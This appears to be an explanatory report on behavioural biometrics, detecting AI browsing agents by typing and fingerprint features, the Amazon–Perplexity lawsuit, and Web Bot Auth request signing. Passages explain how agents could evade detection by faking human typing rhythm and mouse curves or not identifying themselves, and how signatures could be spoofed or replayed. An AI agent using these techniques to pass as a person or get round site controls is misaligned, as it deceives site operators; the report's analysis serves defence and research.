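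Neural networks trained on far more people have largely closed that gap. *TypeNet* (Acien et al., 2020) trained a network on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 users and tested it on up to 100,000 others. The network converts each typing sample into a list of numbers, and these lists are more similar for samples from the same person than for samples from different people. It can therefore verify someone outside its training data from only a few samples of their typing.

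The largest public comparison since then is the Keystroke Verification Challenge, which Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) describe in *KVC-onGoing*. It uses data from more than 185,000 people who read, memorised and typed English sentences. On desktop keyboards, each system had to verify 15,000 people it had not seen in training, using five enrolment sentences from each. Type2Branch (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) won with an equal error rate of 3.33%, about half of TypeNet's 6.76% on the same benchmark. On phones, Type2Branch's rate was 3.61% and TypeNet's was 13.95%.

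Stragapede and colleagues also report the winner's errors at other thresholds. These are the desktop results, restated as detection and false alarm rates:

| Impostors detected | Account holders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51% |
| 96.67% | 3.33% |
| 99% | 11.96% |
| 99.9% | 44.17% |

The result in the first row is far better than any result on the Unix command data. Even so, if a company had 100 impostors in 1,000,000 sessions, only about 1.7% of alerts at that threshold would concern an impostor. The lower rows show that catching 99% of impostors instead of 90% means flagging more than twenty times as many legitimate users.

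Stragapede and colleagues also report an equal error rate of 0.77%, using a separate threshold for each person. That figure is harder to apply because they calculated each person's best threshold from the same 30 scores on which they tested it, and 20 of those scores came from impostors. A company enrolling Anna has no impostor scores for her account, so it would have to guess her threshold from her own typing and other people's.

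### Next week's typing

Each person in the challenge data typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device. The results therefore show that a system can recognise Anna on the same keyboard a few minutes after it first records her typing, but not that it can still do so a month later.

Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, using data from 85 people who typed 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. They compared new attempts with profiles of different ages using four methods, ranging from the scaled Manhattan distance to a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models). Equal error rates were between 14.6% and 27.2% when the profile and attempt came from the same week, and between 25.5% and 37.1% when they were seven weeks apart. Each additional week raised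 the probability of a wrong decision by about 1.7 percentage points, and the ranking of the methods never changed.

These rates are much worse than those from the challenge, even without a time gap. The neural networks probably did worse partly because they were trained on about 51 people at a time instead of many thousands. That can't explain why the scaled Manhattan distance, which needs no such training, had an equal error rate of 21.0%, compared with 9.6% in 2009. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the test, including its different passwords and its comparisons across weeks, but could not tell which factor mattered most. Part of the decline in accuracy over time may also be due to a COVID-19 lockdown in the fifth week, which made participants switch from university computers to their own and raised errors slightly.

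The 2009 result is now mostly out of date as a measure of accuracy, although its winning method is still used as a baseline. The challenge's 3.33% is a fair estimate of what a well-trained system can do within one sitting. For an account that Anna uses for months, the ageing results are more relevant, and they suggest that the system should renew her profile every few weeks. Renewal carries the risk described earlier, that an undetected impostor's behaviour becomes part of the profile. Parkinson and colleagues measured ageing without renewing profiles, so a system that renews them should do better than their figures.

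*Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that checks the rhythm of the password at login, then monitors free typing during the session. If the typing drifts suspiciously, the user has to type the password again. The reported equal error rate of 3.77% applies only to the password check, which they tested on GREYC, a 2009 collection from 133 typists. Asking for the password again is still sensible, because someone who has hijacked an open session may not know it, but a thief who does know it has to imitate Anna's rhythm for only a few characters.

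Most of these experiments compare one person's typing with another's, without any attempt at imitation, a test researchers call a zero-effort attack. González and colleagues warn that such tests are overly optimistic, because forgeries generated from statistical models of typing have had significant success in recent studies. If malware has recorded Anna's keystrokes, the thief has her timings as well as her password and can replay them with software.

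### Mouse movements and browsing habits

A mouse profile records features such as the speed and curvature of movements and the pause before a click. In benchmark tests from the early 2010s, the better detectors had equal error rates of roughly 9% to 12% after about six seconds of movement. This is weaker evidence than typing now provides, but it is available when a user is reading and clicking without typing.

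In *Human-in-the-Loop AI for Cheating Ring Detection* (2024), a neural network that used both keystrokes and mouse movements was better at telling whether two test-takers were the same person than one that used keystrokes alone. The study used data from about 127,000 people who took Duolingo's English test. Its system looks for one person sitting the test under several names, so a match is suspicious. To make the task harder, the researchers paired different people who used the same type of keyboard and mouse or lived in a similar region.

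Browsing habits appear to change more slowly than typing does in the password data. Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, studied 25 months of records from a security toolbar in Japan, with about 150,000 users on an average day. They described each user's day by how often they visited each of the 10,000 most popular websites, giving less weight to sites that everyone visits. They then used a neural network to predict which known user had produced a given day of browsing.

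With more than 50,000 candidates, the network's F1 score settled at around 0.4. Among 150,000 users, it could rule out 94.6% of the others on average, and for more than half of the browsing days it narrowed the field to fewer than ten people. Combining several days of browsing improved the results considerably. With 25,000 candidates and 50 days of new browsing, the network named the right person in 71.5% of cases. The F1 score for a single day fell gradually from 0.571 to 0.339 as the newest training data aged to about 18 months.

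Crichton and colleagues tested whether advertisers could keep track of people who delete their cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a returning browser. This was a test of identification, so the scores do not translate directly into a detection rate for impostors. Verification is easier in one respect, because a monitor can reject a thief by detecting that the browsing doesn't fit Anna, without identifying the thief. But the monitor also has to accept Anna on her unusual days. Although about 81% of the average user's days became identifiable, most users had at least one day that gave the network almost no identifying information. A monitor that treated every such day as suspicious would raise false alarms about most users.

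Speed is another limitation. The first five page requests, typically made within a minute, ruled out between 78% and 85% of the other users. In a pool of 25,000, that leaves several thousand people who could have made those requests. A thief who goes straight to the payroll site and leaves may never visit a site that distinguishes Anna from her colleagues.

The study appeared in 2025, but its data end in February 2021 and come entirely from desktop users of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft has since retired. Habits probably still change slowly among people who browse for themselves. This is less certain for people who now ask a chatbot questions they would once have answered by visiting several websites.

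### The Amazon case

In December 2025 several outlets reported that Amazon had caught a North Korean worker through keystrokes. The case was not a success of typing-based verification, though it is easily mistaken for one. The closest thing to a first-hand account is what Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Bloomberg, and other outlets relied on it.

heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reports that Amazon had outsourced a system administrator's job to a staffing agency, which believed it had hired someone in Arizona. Amazon sent a laptop there, and the laptop's security software raised an alarm because keystrokes were taking about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers. According to Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Detects North Korean Worker Disguised as Partner Employee*, Schmidt said the delay should be only a few tens of milliseconds for someone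 working within the United States. Amazon then watched the worker for several days and obtained the job application before concluding that the worker was North Korean.

The suspicion is reasonable given how fast signals travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. Amazon's headquarters in Seattle is roughly 1,800 kilometres from Arizona, so a signal between them needs at least 9 milliseconds, plus routing time. If someone overseas controls the laptop remotely, each keystroke must first cross an ocean to reach it, and the reported 110 milliseconds presumably includes that extra leg.

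But the delay contains no information about how the worker types. Suppose someone presses "a" at 0 milliseconds and "n" at 150. With a constant delay of 110 milliseconds, the keystrokes arrive at 110 and 260, still 150 milliseconds apart. The delay cancels out of every gap and hold time. Only a connection whose delay varies from key to key would distort the rhythm, and it would do so for honest users as well.

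A typing profile would probably have missed this worker. The worker was hired under the false identity, so Amazon had no record of an earlier, genuine employee's typing. Any profile built after the laptop arrived would have described the North Korean worker's own typing. Amazon instead relied on a mismatch between the employee's claimed location and how long the signals took. The same check would miss an impostor who really was in Arizona, and it could flag an honest employee who used a satellite connection or routed traffic through another country.

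A delay of this kind can therefore justify an investigation but not an accusation. Amazon also had reasons to take a weak signal seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that North Korean IT workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the preceding 12 months, in a scheme to earn money for their government despite sanctions. *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* (Underhill, 2025) reports Schmidt as saying that Amazon caught such workers only because it was already searching for them. Amazon therefore had higher prior odds that a worker was an impostor than a company with no such suspicion would have.

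### When the account holder hands over the work

Suppose Anna lets an AI assistant answer her email and book her travel through her account. The behaviour on the account changes, but nobody is impersonating her. A verification system that reports "this is not Anna" has correctly detected that she isn't typing, but this doesn't show that a thief is using the account. The same would happen if a human secretary typed letters she dictated.

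What the monitor records depends on how the assistant works. If the assistant calls the email service's software directly, there are no keystrokes or mouse movements to score, and the monitor has to treat their absence as either normal or suspicious. If the assistant operates a browser, the monitor receives clicks and typed text, but they come from the assistant's software instead of Anna. Her browsing profile also stops being a reliable guide, since the assistant may visit forty hotel sites in the time she would take to read one.

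The company could stop the false alarms by adding the assistant's activity to Anna's profile, but a thief who ran the same assistant product with her stolen password would then match part of the profile. A token that names both Anna and the assistant avoids this problem, because the company can apply the typing check only to sessions in which Anna is supposed to be at the keyboard. The token doesn't help if she gives the assistant her password, because the login then looks like her own.

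The opposite mistake is also possible. Anna may be typing a report in one window while the assistant sends email from another. The monitor correctly verifies her typing, but she did not write the email. Keystroke verification shows who is at the keyboard but not who caused each action taken through the account.

Even if Anna has given permission, her bank may forbid customers to share access with anyone, whether a spouse or a program. The bank would then consider the session unauthorised, but Anna would not think anyone had impersonated her. A defender has to decide in advance which of these situations should count as an incident, because the behavioural score will be high in all of them.

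### Rules for monitoring people

NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management* (SP 800-63B-4) allows but does not require session monitoring, sometimes called continuous authentication, which is the ongoing evaluation of a session to detect possible fraud. The characteristics it lists include usage patterns, typing cadence, device and browser details, location and IP address. If an organisation detects possible fraud, it should respond, for example by making the user log in again, ending the session or notifying support staff. NIST warns that most of these characteristics have privacy implications, and requires organisations to cover them in a privacy risk assessment.

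European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data to include behavioural characteristics that, after technical processing, "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. The word "confirm" suggests that checking Anna against her own record is enough, even without searching for her among other people. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This rule probably covers a typing profile built to recognise Anna but not a measurement of network delay, which is still personal data if the company can connect it to her.

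European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse consent to an employer, so the employer will usually need another exception. It may also have to assess the risks formally before it starts. Article 22 generally gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them. Dismissing Anna because of an anomaly score would almost certainly count as such a decision, but asking her to log in again is unlikely to.

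American law on typing data varies by state. California's privacy statute names keystroke patterns among its examples of biometric information. Illinois's biometric privacy law, the source of many lawsuits over fingerprints and face scans, does not include typing rhythm in its list of covered identifiers.

The main advantages of monitoring are that it continues after login, when a stolen session would otherwise go unchallenged, and requires no action from the user. It also needs no special hardware. Stragapede and colleagues call typing a privacy-friendly biometric because they found only modest differences between demographic groups and because a typing sample, unlike a photograph of a face, doesn't show someone's age or gender at a glance. For the winning desktop system, accuracy ranged from 94.42% for women aged 45 to 79 to 96.77% for men aged 18 to 26. The error rate was therefore about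 70% higher for the women, at 5.58% compared with 3.23%.

"Privacy-friendly" seems too generous a description for typing-based verification. Stragapede and colleagues themselves cite studies that predicted gender, age, emotions and mother tongue from typing. A system that requires no extra action from users can also monitor them without their noticing. The same profile that protects Anna's work account could link her to an anonymous account elsewhere, and she cannot replace her typing rhythm as she would a stolen password. Type2Branch also records which keys are pressed, not just their timings, so anyone who collects its raw data can read what the person typed.

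The evidence on accuracy also limits what an employer can fairly do with an alert. An injured hand or a new keyboard can change someone's timings, and people with conditions that affect movement may vary more from day to day than the system allows for. At a threshold that catches 99% of impostors, the best system in the challenge flagged about one legitimate user in eight. That may be tolerable if flagged users only have to log in again, but not if they are locked out of their accounts on payday.

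Some of the privacy problem disappears if Anna's own device makes the comparison and sends out only the result, not her raw keystrokes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a GDPR exemption along these lines, for verification in which the person alone controls the biometric data or the means of using it. However, this works only for sessions on a device that holds Anna's profile. If a thief logs in from another laptop, there is no profile on it to compare the thief's typing with, so the company would have to treat the unfamiliar device itself as the warning sign.

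## Can a website tell an AI agent from a person?

When Anna's AI assistant visits a shop's website for her, the shop often has no profile of her, so it has to look for general differences between programs and people. It has reason to look because software that can buy Anna a keyboard can also test stolen passwords on thousands of accounts or buy up concert tickets for resale.

### Two kinds of evidence

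Some of the evidence is technical. A script on the page can read the visitor's screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. The server can also see the IP address, the encryption methods the browser offers when it connects, and the headers sent with each request, one of which names the browser. The rest of the evidence comes from how the visitor types, scrolls, moves the mouse and clicks.

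Websites have little technical evidence for identifying an AI agent that runs in an ordinary browser on the user's own computer. The site receives the fingerprint of the user's computer, the IP address of their home connection, and the browser's real name. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran three different agents on the same MacBook and got the same fingerprint from all three. If Anna shops in the morning and her AI agent shops from the same laptop in the afternoon, there may be no technical difference for the site to detect.

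Agents that run on their maker's servers are easier to recognise. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri. It sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, yet it pasted text with Ctrl+V, where a Mac user would press Cmd+V.

Some agents sign their requests so that websites can identify them, but signing is voluntary. Four of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues studied do not sign their requests.

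### The FP-Agent experiment

Wang and colleagues built a test website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording. They tested five commercial agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split equally among the three tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

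The researchers reduced each session to 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. They then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to assign sessions to the right agent or to a "human" class. It learned from 80% of the data, and they tested it on the other 20%. These are its F1 scores, averaged over the classes:

| Features used | Seven agents | Seven agents and people |
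|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The errors behind the browser features' score of 0.822 were among Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which shared fingerprints, not between people and agents. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent because the locally run agents used the researchers' machines and the students used their own. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups by learning to recognise the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share fingerprints in practice.

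The behavioural result has a more convincing explanation, because most of the agents entered text in ways that people can't or rarely do.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average hold time | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Keystrokes | 97 ms | 120 ms |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 53 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes, but only for the last 20 characters of a long text | 11 ms | 9.5 ms |
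| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 10 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the field directly, or typed if told to | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted | – | – |

The gap here is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. At these speeds, typing a 200-character forum post takes a person about 44 seconds, Manus 11 seconds and Claude for Chrome 0.3 seconds. People's gaps also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed.

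Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as people did, so corrections were a less useful clue than one might expect. Manus apparently used the key to clear a field before filling it, while Skyvern typed a text, deleted it and typed an equivalent one.

The agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to an element in no measurable time, probably because they had read the page's code and knew where the element was. Other agents moved down the page in short bursts, which would suit an agent that takes a new screenshot after each step. People usually scrolled for longer than the agents, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled for longer still. People also left a continuous mouse trail, while the agents' pointers appeared at the target and clicked.

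Many of these habits come from the harness rather than the language model. Skyvern's source code sets an interval of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, close to the 9.5 milliseconds that Wang and colleagues measured. A developer could replace that constant with slower, irregular delays in a few lines of code. Instructions can also change how an agent enters text. Claude for Chrome switched from filling fields to typing because the prompt for the forum task included an instruction to type, but the other agents that didn't normally type ignored it.

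### New tasks and short visits

Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third to see whether it would work on an unfamiliar kind of page.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Detectors that used behaviour alone did much worse than in the first test. A shop can train a detector on its own pages, but a company selling one detector to many websites should expect a similar drop. The averages do not show how many of the new errors involved mixing up an agent and a person, which matters more to most sites than mixing up two agents.

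Adding browser features seems to restore most of the lost performance. The improvement may be real for agents that run on their makers' servers, such as Manus. For the other agents it is probably largely an artefact, because the same few laptops produced both the training and the test sessions, and a laptop's fingerprint doesn't change with the task. The classifier would lose this advantage when an agent ran on a customer's machine.

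The researchers also measured how long a visitor had to be observed before the classifier's score levelled off. This took about one minute with both kinds of features and about three minutes with behaviour alone. The agents typically finished a whole task within three minutes, so a shop relying on behaviour alone would get its most reliable result at about the time the order went through.

Wang and colleagues also tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, by turning them on and sending all seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of bots that identify themselves. It also blocked some requests from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents still completed the tasks.

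FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but it had trained on those agents on the same website, and Cloudflare had not. The comparison still shows that a blocklist of declared bots misses agents that don't identify themselves as bots. It provides little evidence about Cloudflare's paid products, which the researchers did not test.

### MARK and the network layers

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) present MARK, a system that records four layers of evidence: the timing of requests, the TLS handshake that sets up an encrypted connection, the HTTP headers, and behaviour on the page. They tested it on AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with three conventional web crawlers. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits, and 30 people made one visit each.

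The test site had seven pages with small traps and puzzles. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. On another, a confirmation appeared between 1.5 and 3 seconds after the click. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier made of many randomised decision trees on each of the four layers separately, then on all of them together.

| Evidence | Accuracy over all classes | F1 for people |
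|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| TLS | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behaviour | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four | 100% | 1.00 |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which don't run the page's scripts and so produce no behavioural record. They were still easy to identify, with F1 scores of 0.98 or higher on all three network layers.

TLS and headers distinguished people from agents fairly well and failed mainly at telling one agent from another. Google's agent got an F1 score of zero on both because its traces were almost identical to those from Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. All three used headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window, and their headers revealed this. Browser Use concealed it better, but 89% of its requests had combinations of headers that a real browser would not send, such as a request for an image embedded in a page with a header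 indicating that the request came from no page.

These clues depend on the agent using its own automated browser. An extension inside Anna's everyday Chrome would send Chrome's normal headers, so MARK's technical results probably don't apply to agents like Claude for Chrome.

The perfect accuracy also required the complete session. After three requests, the F1 score for all four layers combined was only somewhat above 60%. An ordinary web page can trigger dozens of requests while it loads, so after three the visitor may not have touched the mouse, and the classifier has to rely on TLS and headers. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a harmless page in front of the protected content to give the site time to collect more evidence. An F1 score of 60% might justify showing that extra page, but it would hardly justify blocking a visitor.

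### How far to trust the near-perfect scores

A random split can make a classifier look better than it is if the same person's sessions end up in both the training and the test data. Wang and colleagues describe an 80–20 split but no step to keep each student's sessions together. If they split the sessions at random and each student contributed nine, about 87% of the students would appear in both sets. This overlap matters most for browser features, because there were about as many human fingerprints as students and the classifier could have memorised them. It probably matters little for typing, because even a student who was not in the training data would not leave only half a millisecond between keys.

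Kang and colleagues avoided this problem because each person contributed one session and every test used sessions that the classifier had not seen. But to protect participants' privacy, they had all 30 people use the researchers' laptop. The network features that identified people may therefore have partly identified that laptop. When they removed the features most likely to reveal the source, the F1 score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 on TLS, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 on headers.

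The test site may also have contributed to MARK's perfect behavioural score. Four of the six agents skipped the delayed-confirmation task in all 30 of their sessions, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared on hovering. The classifier's features include which pages a visitor opened and which tasks it completed. These differences help separate six agents on seven known pages, but a shop would have to find equivalent differences on its own site.

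The number of people was also small. FP-Agent's test set had about 109 human sessions, and the combined classifier got all of them right. Even if its true false alarm rate were 2.7%, a test of that size would show no false alarms about one time in 20. For MARK's 30 people, the corresponding rate is 9.5%. These are upper limits, and the real rates could be far lower. But neither experiment rules out a rate of 2.7%, at which a shop with a million human visits a day would wrongly flag 27,000 of them.

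The students in the human comparison group were doing set tasks, so they may also not behave like ordinary visitors. The most important feature in FP-Agent's combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted text, but people often paste addresses and discount codes, and many let a password manager fill in the login form. Someone who uses a screen reader or navigates by keyboard may produce no mouse movements. A site that blocked visitors on this evidence could shut out disabled customers, so it should test its detector on them first.

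New and updated agents are a further difficulty. FP-Agent sorts every visitor into one of eight classes, seven for specific agents and one for people, so it would mislabel any new agent released after its training. Kang and colleagues did not test MARK on later versions of the agents, and they expect it to perform worse as agents change. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed even during Wang and colleagues' experiment.

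The largest gap in the evidence is that neither team tested an agent built to pass as a person. Kang and colleagues argue that imitation would take a lot of effort, especially for TLS, where it means altering the browser's encryption code. An agent inside the user's own browser avoids this problem because the browser's TLS handshake is genuine. It only has to fake behaviour, and forged typing has already had some success against systems that verify individuals. Passing as a person should be easier than passing as a particular person, because any plausible typing rhythm will do.

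For now, a website can probably recognise most unmodified agents if it has trained a detector on their behaviour and can watch them for at least a minute. There is much less reason to expect it to catch an attacker who has put some work into making the agent type more slowly and move the mouse in curves.

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

An AI agent in an ordinary browser can pass as a person without imitating one, simply by not identifying itself as an agent. Amazon and Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, are in a lawsuit over whether a company may send such an agent into an online shop that objects.

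Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The browser requests the pages from Amazon, so Amazon receives traffic from the customer's machine, through the customer's account.

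Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The main federal law at issue is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It also argued that an agent does more than a browser that passively displays pages, and noted that Perplexity had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

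Perplexity replied that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

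On 9 March 2026 a district court in California barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customer had given permission, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August.

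The appeals court reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that because the Assistant is a tool, the person accessing Amazon is the user. It also reasoned that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

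On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as FindLaw reported. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court because the appeal concerned only the temporary ban.

Under the August decision, Amazon can't rely on the hacking laws to exclude an agent that runs on the shopper's machine in this way. As Rijo notes, it can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. That makes detection more important, because a shop has to recognise an undeclared agent before it can enforce a rule against it.

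Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, both in the amended complaint it filed on 21 September and in its other recent action, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August decision accepted an account in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so evidence of a direct connection could reopen the question of who accesses what.

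The other action was against Meta. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent uses passwords from secure storage and can't see them. Amazon says shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon that weekend got a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating its conditions of use, so Amazon evidently has some way to recognise Muse without the agent identifying itself.

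## How are false claims to be an AI agent exposed?

Some programs falsely give the name of an AI agent because some sites admit known agents and block other automated visitors.

Such names became more valuable in July 2025, when Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies) unless a site's owner allows them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes this as the first time a major infrastructure provider made non-human access opt-in. Shops have a reason to make exceptions because an AI assistant may bring a paying customer. According to IT Brief, many sites admit known crawlers based on the user-agent string, the line of text in each request that names the visitor's software. A scraper can therefore get the same access by sending the same text.

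Most figures on how often AI agents are impersonated come from companies that sell protection against bots, which have an interest in making the problem look serious. DataDome, one of these companies, found in early 2026 that PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, with nearly 2.4% of requests under its name fraudulent, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind*. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials. On many sites, an attacker doesn't need a false name. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that DataDome tried ten automated test visitors on 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through.

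### From a name to a signature

The user-agent string is the weakest evidence of identity because the visitor writes it. Even honest agents have a reason to send an uninformative one. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display correctly.

Network addresses are harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes the ranges of IP addresses that its machines use, and the site compares them with the address a request came from. An impostor can't simply make up an address, because the site's reply would go to that address instead of to the impostor.

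Sites can check an agent's IP address only if its operator publishes the addresses it uses. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* listed Anthropic's ClaudeBot and xAI's crawler as having no official ranges, which left sites with only the user-agent string. Either company may have changed this since. Many agents also run on rented cloud machines, where it can be unclear who is using an address. An agent in a user's browser uses that person's home IP address, which no operator could list.

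Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose that agents sign their requests instead. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the site's domain or the page's full address, the web address of the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time.
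3. The site reads the key's web address from the request and fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The site checks the signature with that key and checks that it has not expired. If both checks succeed, the site attributes the request to the key's web address and applies whatever rule it has for that agent.

An impostor can write a famous agent's key address into a request, but it doesn't have the agent's private key, so its signature fails the check. This protection depends on the site recording which address each key came from. If a site stored only the keys, the impostor could first send a request that pointed to its own public key, which the site would fetch and store. It could then send a second request that pointed to the famous agent's address but was signed with the impostor's key. The site would find a matching stored key and credit the request to the famous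 agent. Meunier and Major warn that the genuine operator could neither detect nor stop this, because the site would never contact the operator's address.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and sign valid requests, so a site still needs a list of the domains it trusts. If it admitted every signed visitor, it would also admit an impostor using a misspelling of a famous domain.

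The signature may also cover as little of the request as the site's domain, leaving out the page. Suppose an agent signs a request for a product page and sets the signature to expire after 24 hours, the longest period Meunier and Major recommend. Someone who copied the signature from a log an hour later could attach it to login attempts at the same shop for the remaining 23 hours. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page's address and choosing a shorter expiry time. The site can also require a unique value in each signature. Form entries stay unprotected unless the agent also signs a digest of them.

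A stolen key is a more lasting problem, because the protocol has no way to revoke one. The operator can only remove the key from its published list and wait for each site to fetch the new version. In the draft's example, sites may keep their copy for a day.

Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, since most web requests don't carry one. That is right for a visitor who makes no claim about their identity. But if an operator has announced that its agent signs every request, an unsigned request under that agent's name probably comes from someone else. This inference depends on the operator keeping its promise, and it fails if a server between the agent and the site has removed the signature.

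Several large companies already use the protocol. Cloudflare added it to its programme for verified bots on the day it began blocking AI crawlers by default, according to Crawlbase (2026). Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* also lists AWS and Akamai as supporters, and includes OpenAI, Manus and Browserbase among the operators that sign requests. The protocol is not yet a formal standard. The specifications were due by 30 April 2026, according to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, but in September Meunier and Major's text was still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

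Most agents still don't prove who they are. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, another seller of bot protection, found no verified identity disclosure in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions on its customers' sites between July and September 2026. A shop that admitted only verified agents would therefore turn away nearly all the legitimate ones.

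Websites can also block an agent because it identifies itself honestly, as Cloudflare's free controls did to Manus in the FP-Agent experiment. An operator that expects websites to refuse its agent has a reason to let it pass as an ordinary browser.

### A marketplace and a telecom carrier

Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes two cases from Cequence, a company that sells bot protection. In the first, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visits came from a credential stuffing operation, in which attackers try stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk.

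Genuine agents rarely visit only sign-in pages. Cequence examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. In 85% of them, the agent only read pages or compared products, and in about one in seven it went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Even if all of the latter were sign-ins, the chance that ten visits picked at random would all be sign-ins is (1/7)^10, or about 1 in 280 million. Visits from one source are not independent, so the real chance is higher, but the marketplace had 414,210 visits to judge from. An agent working for a real customer would also usually have the right password, and would do something after signing in.

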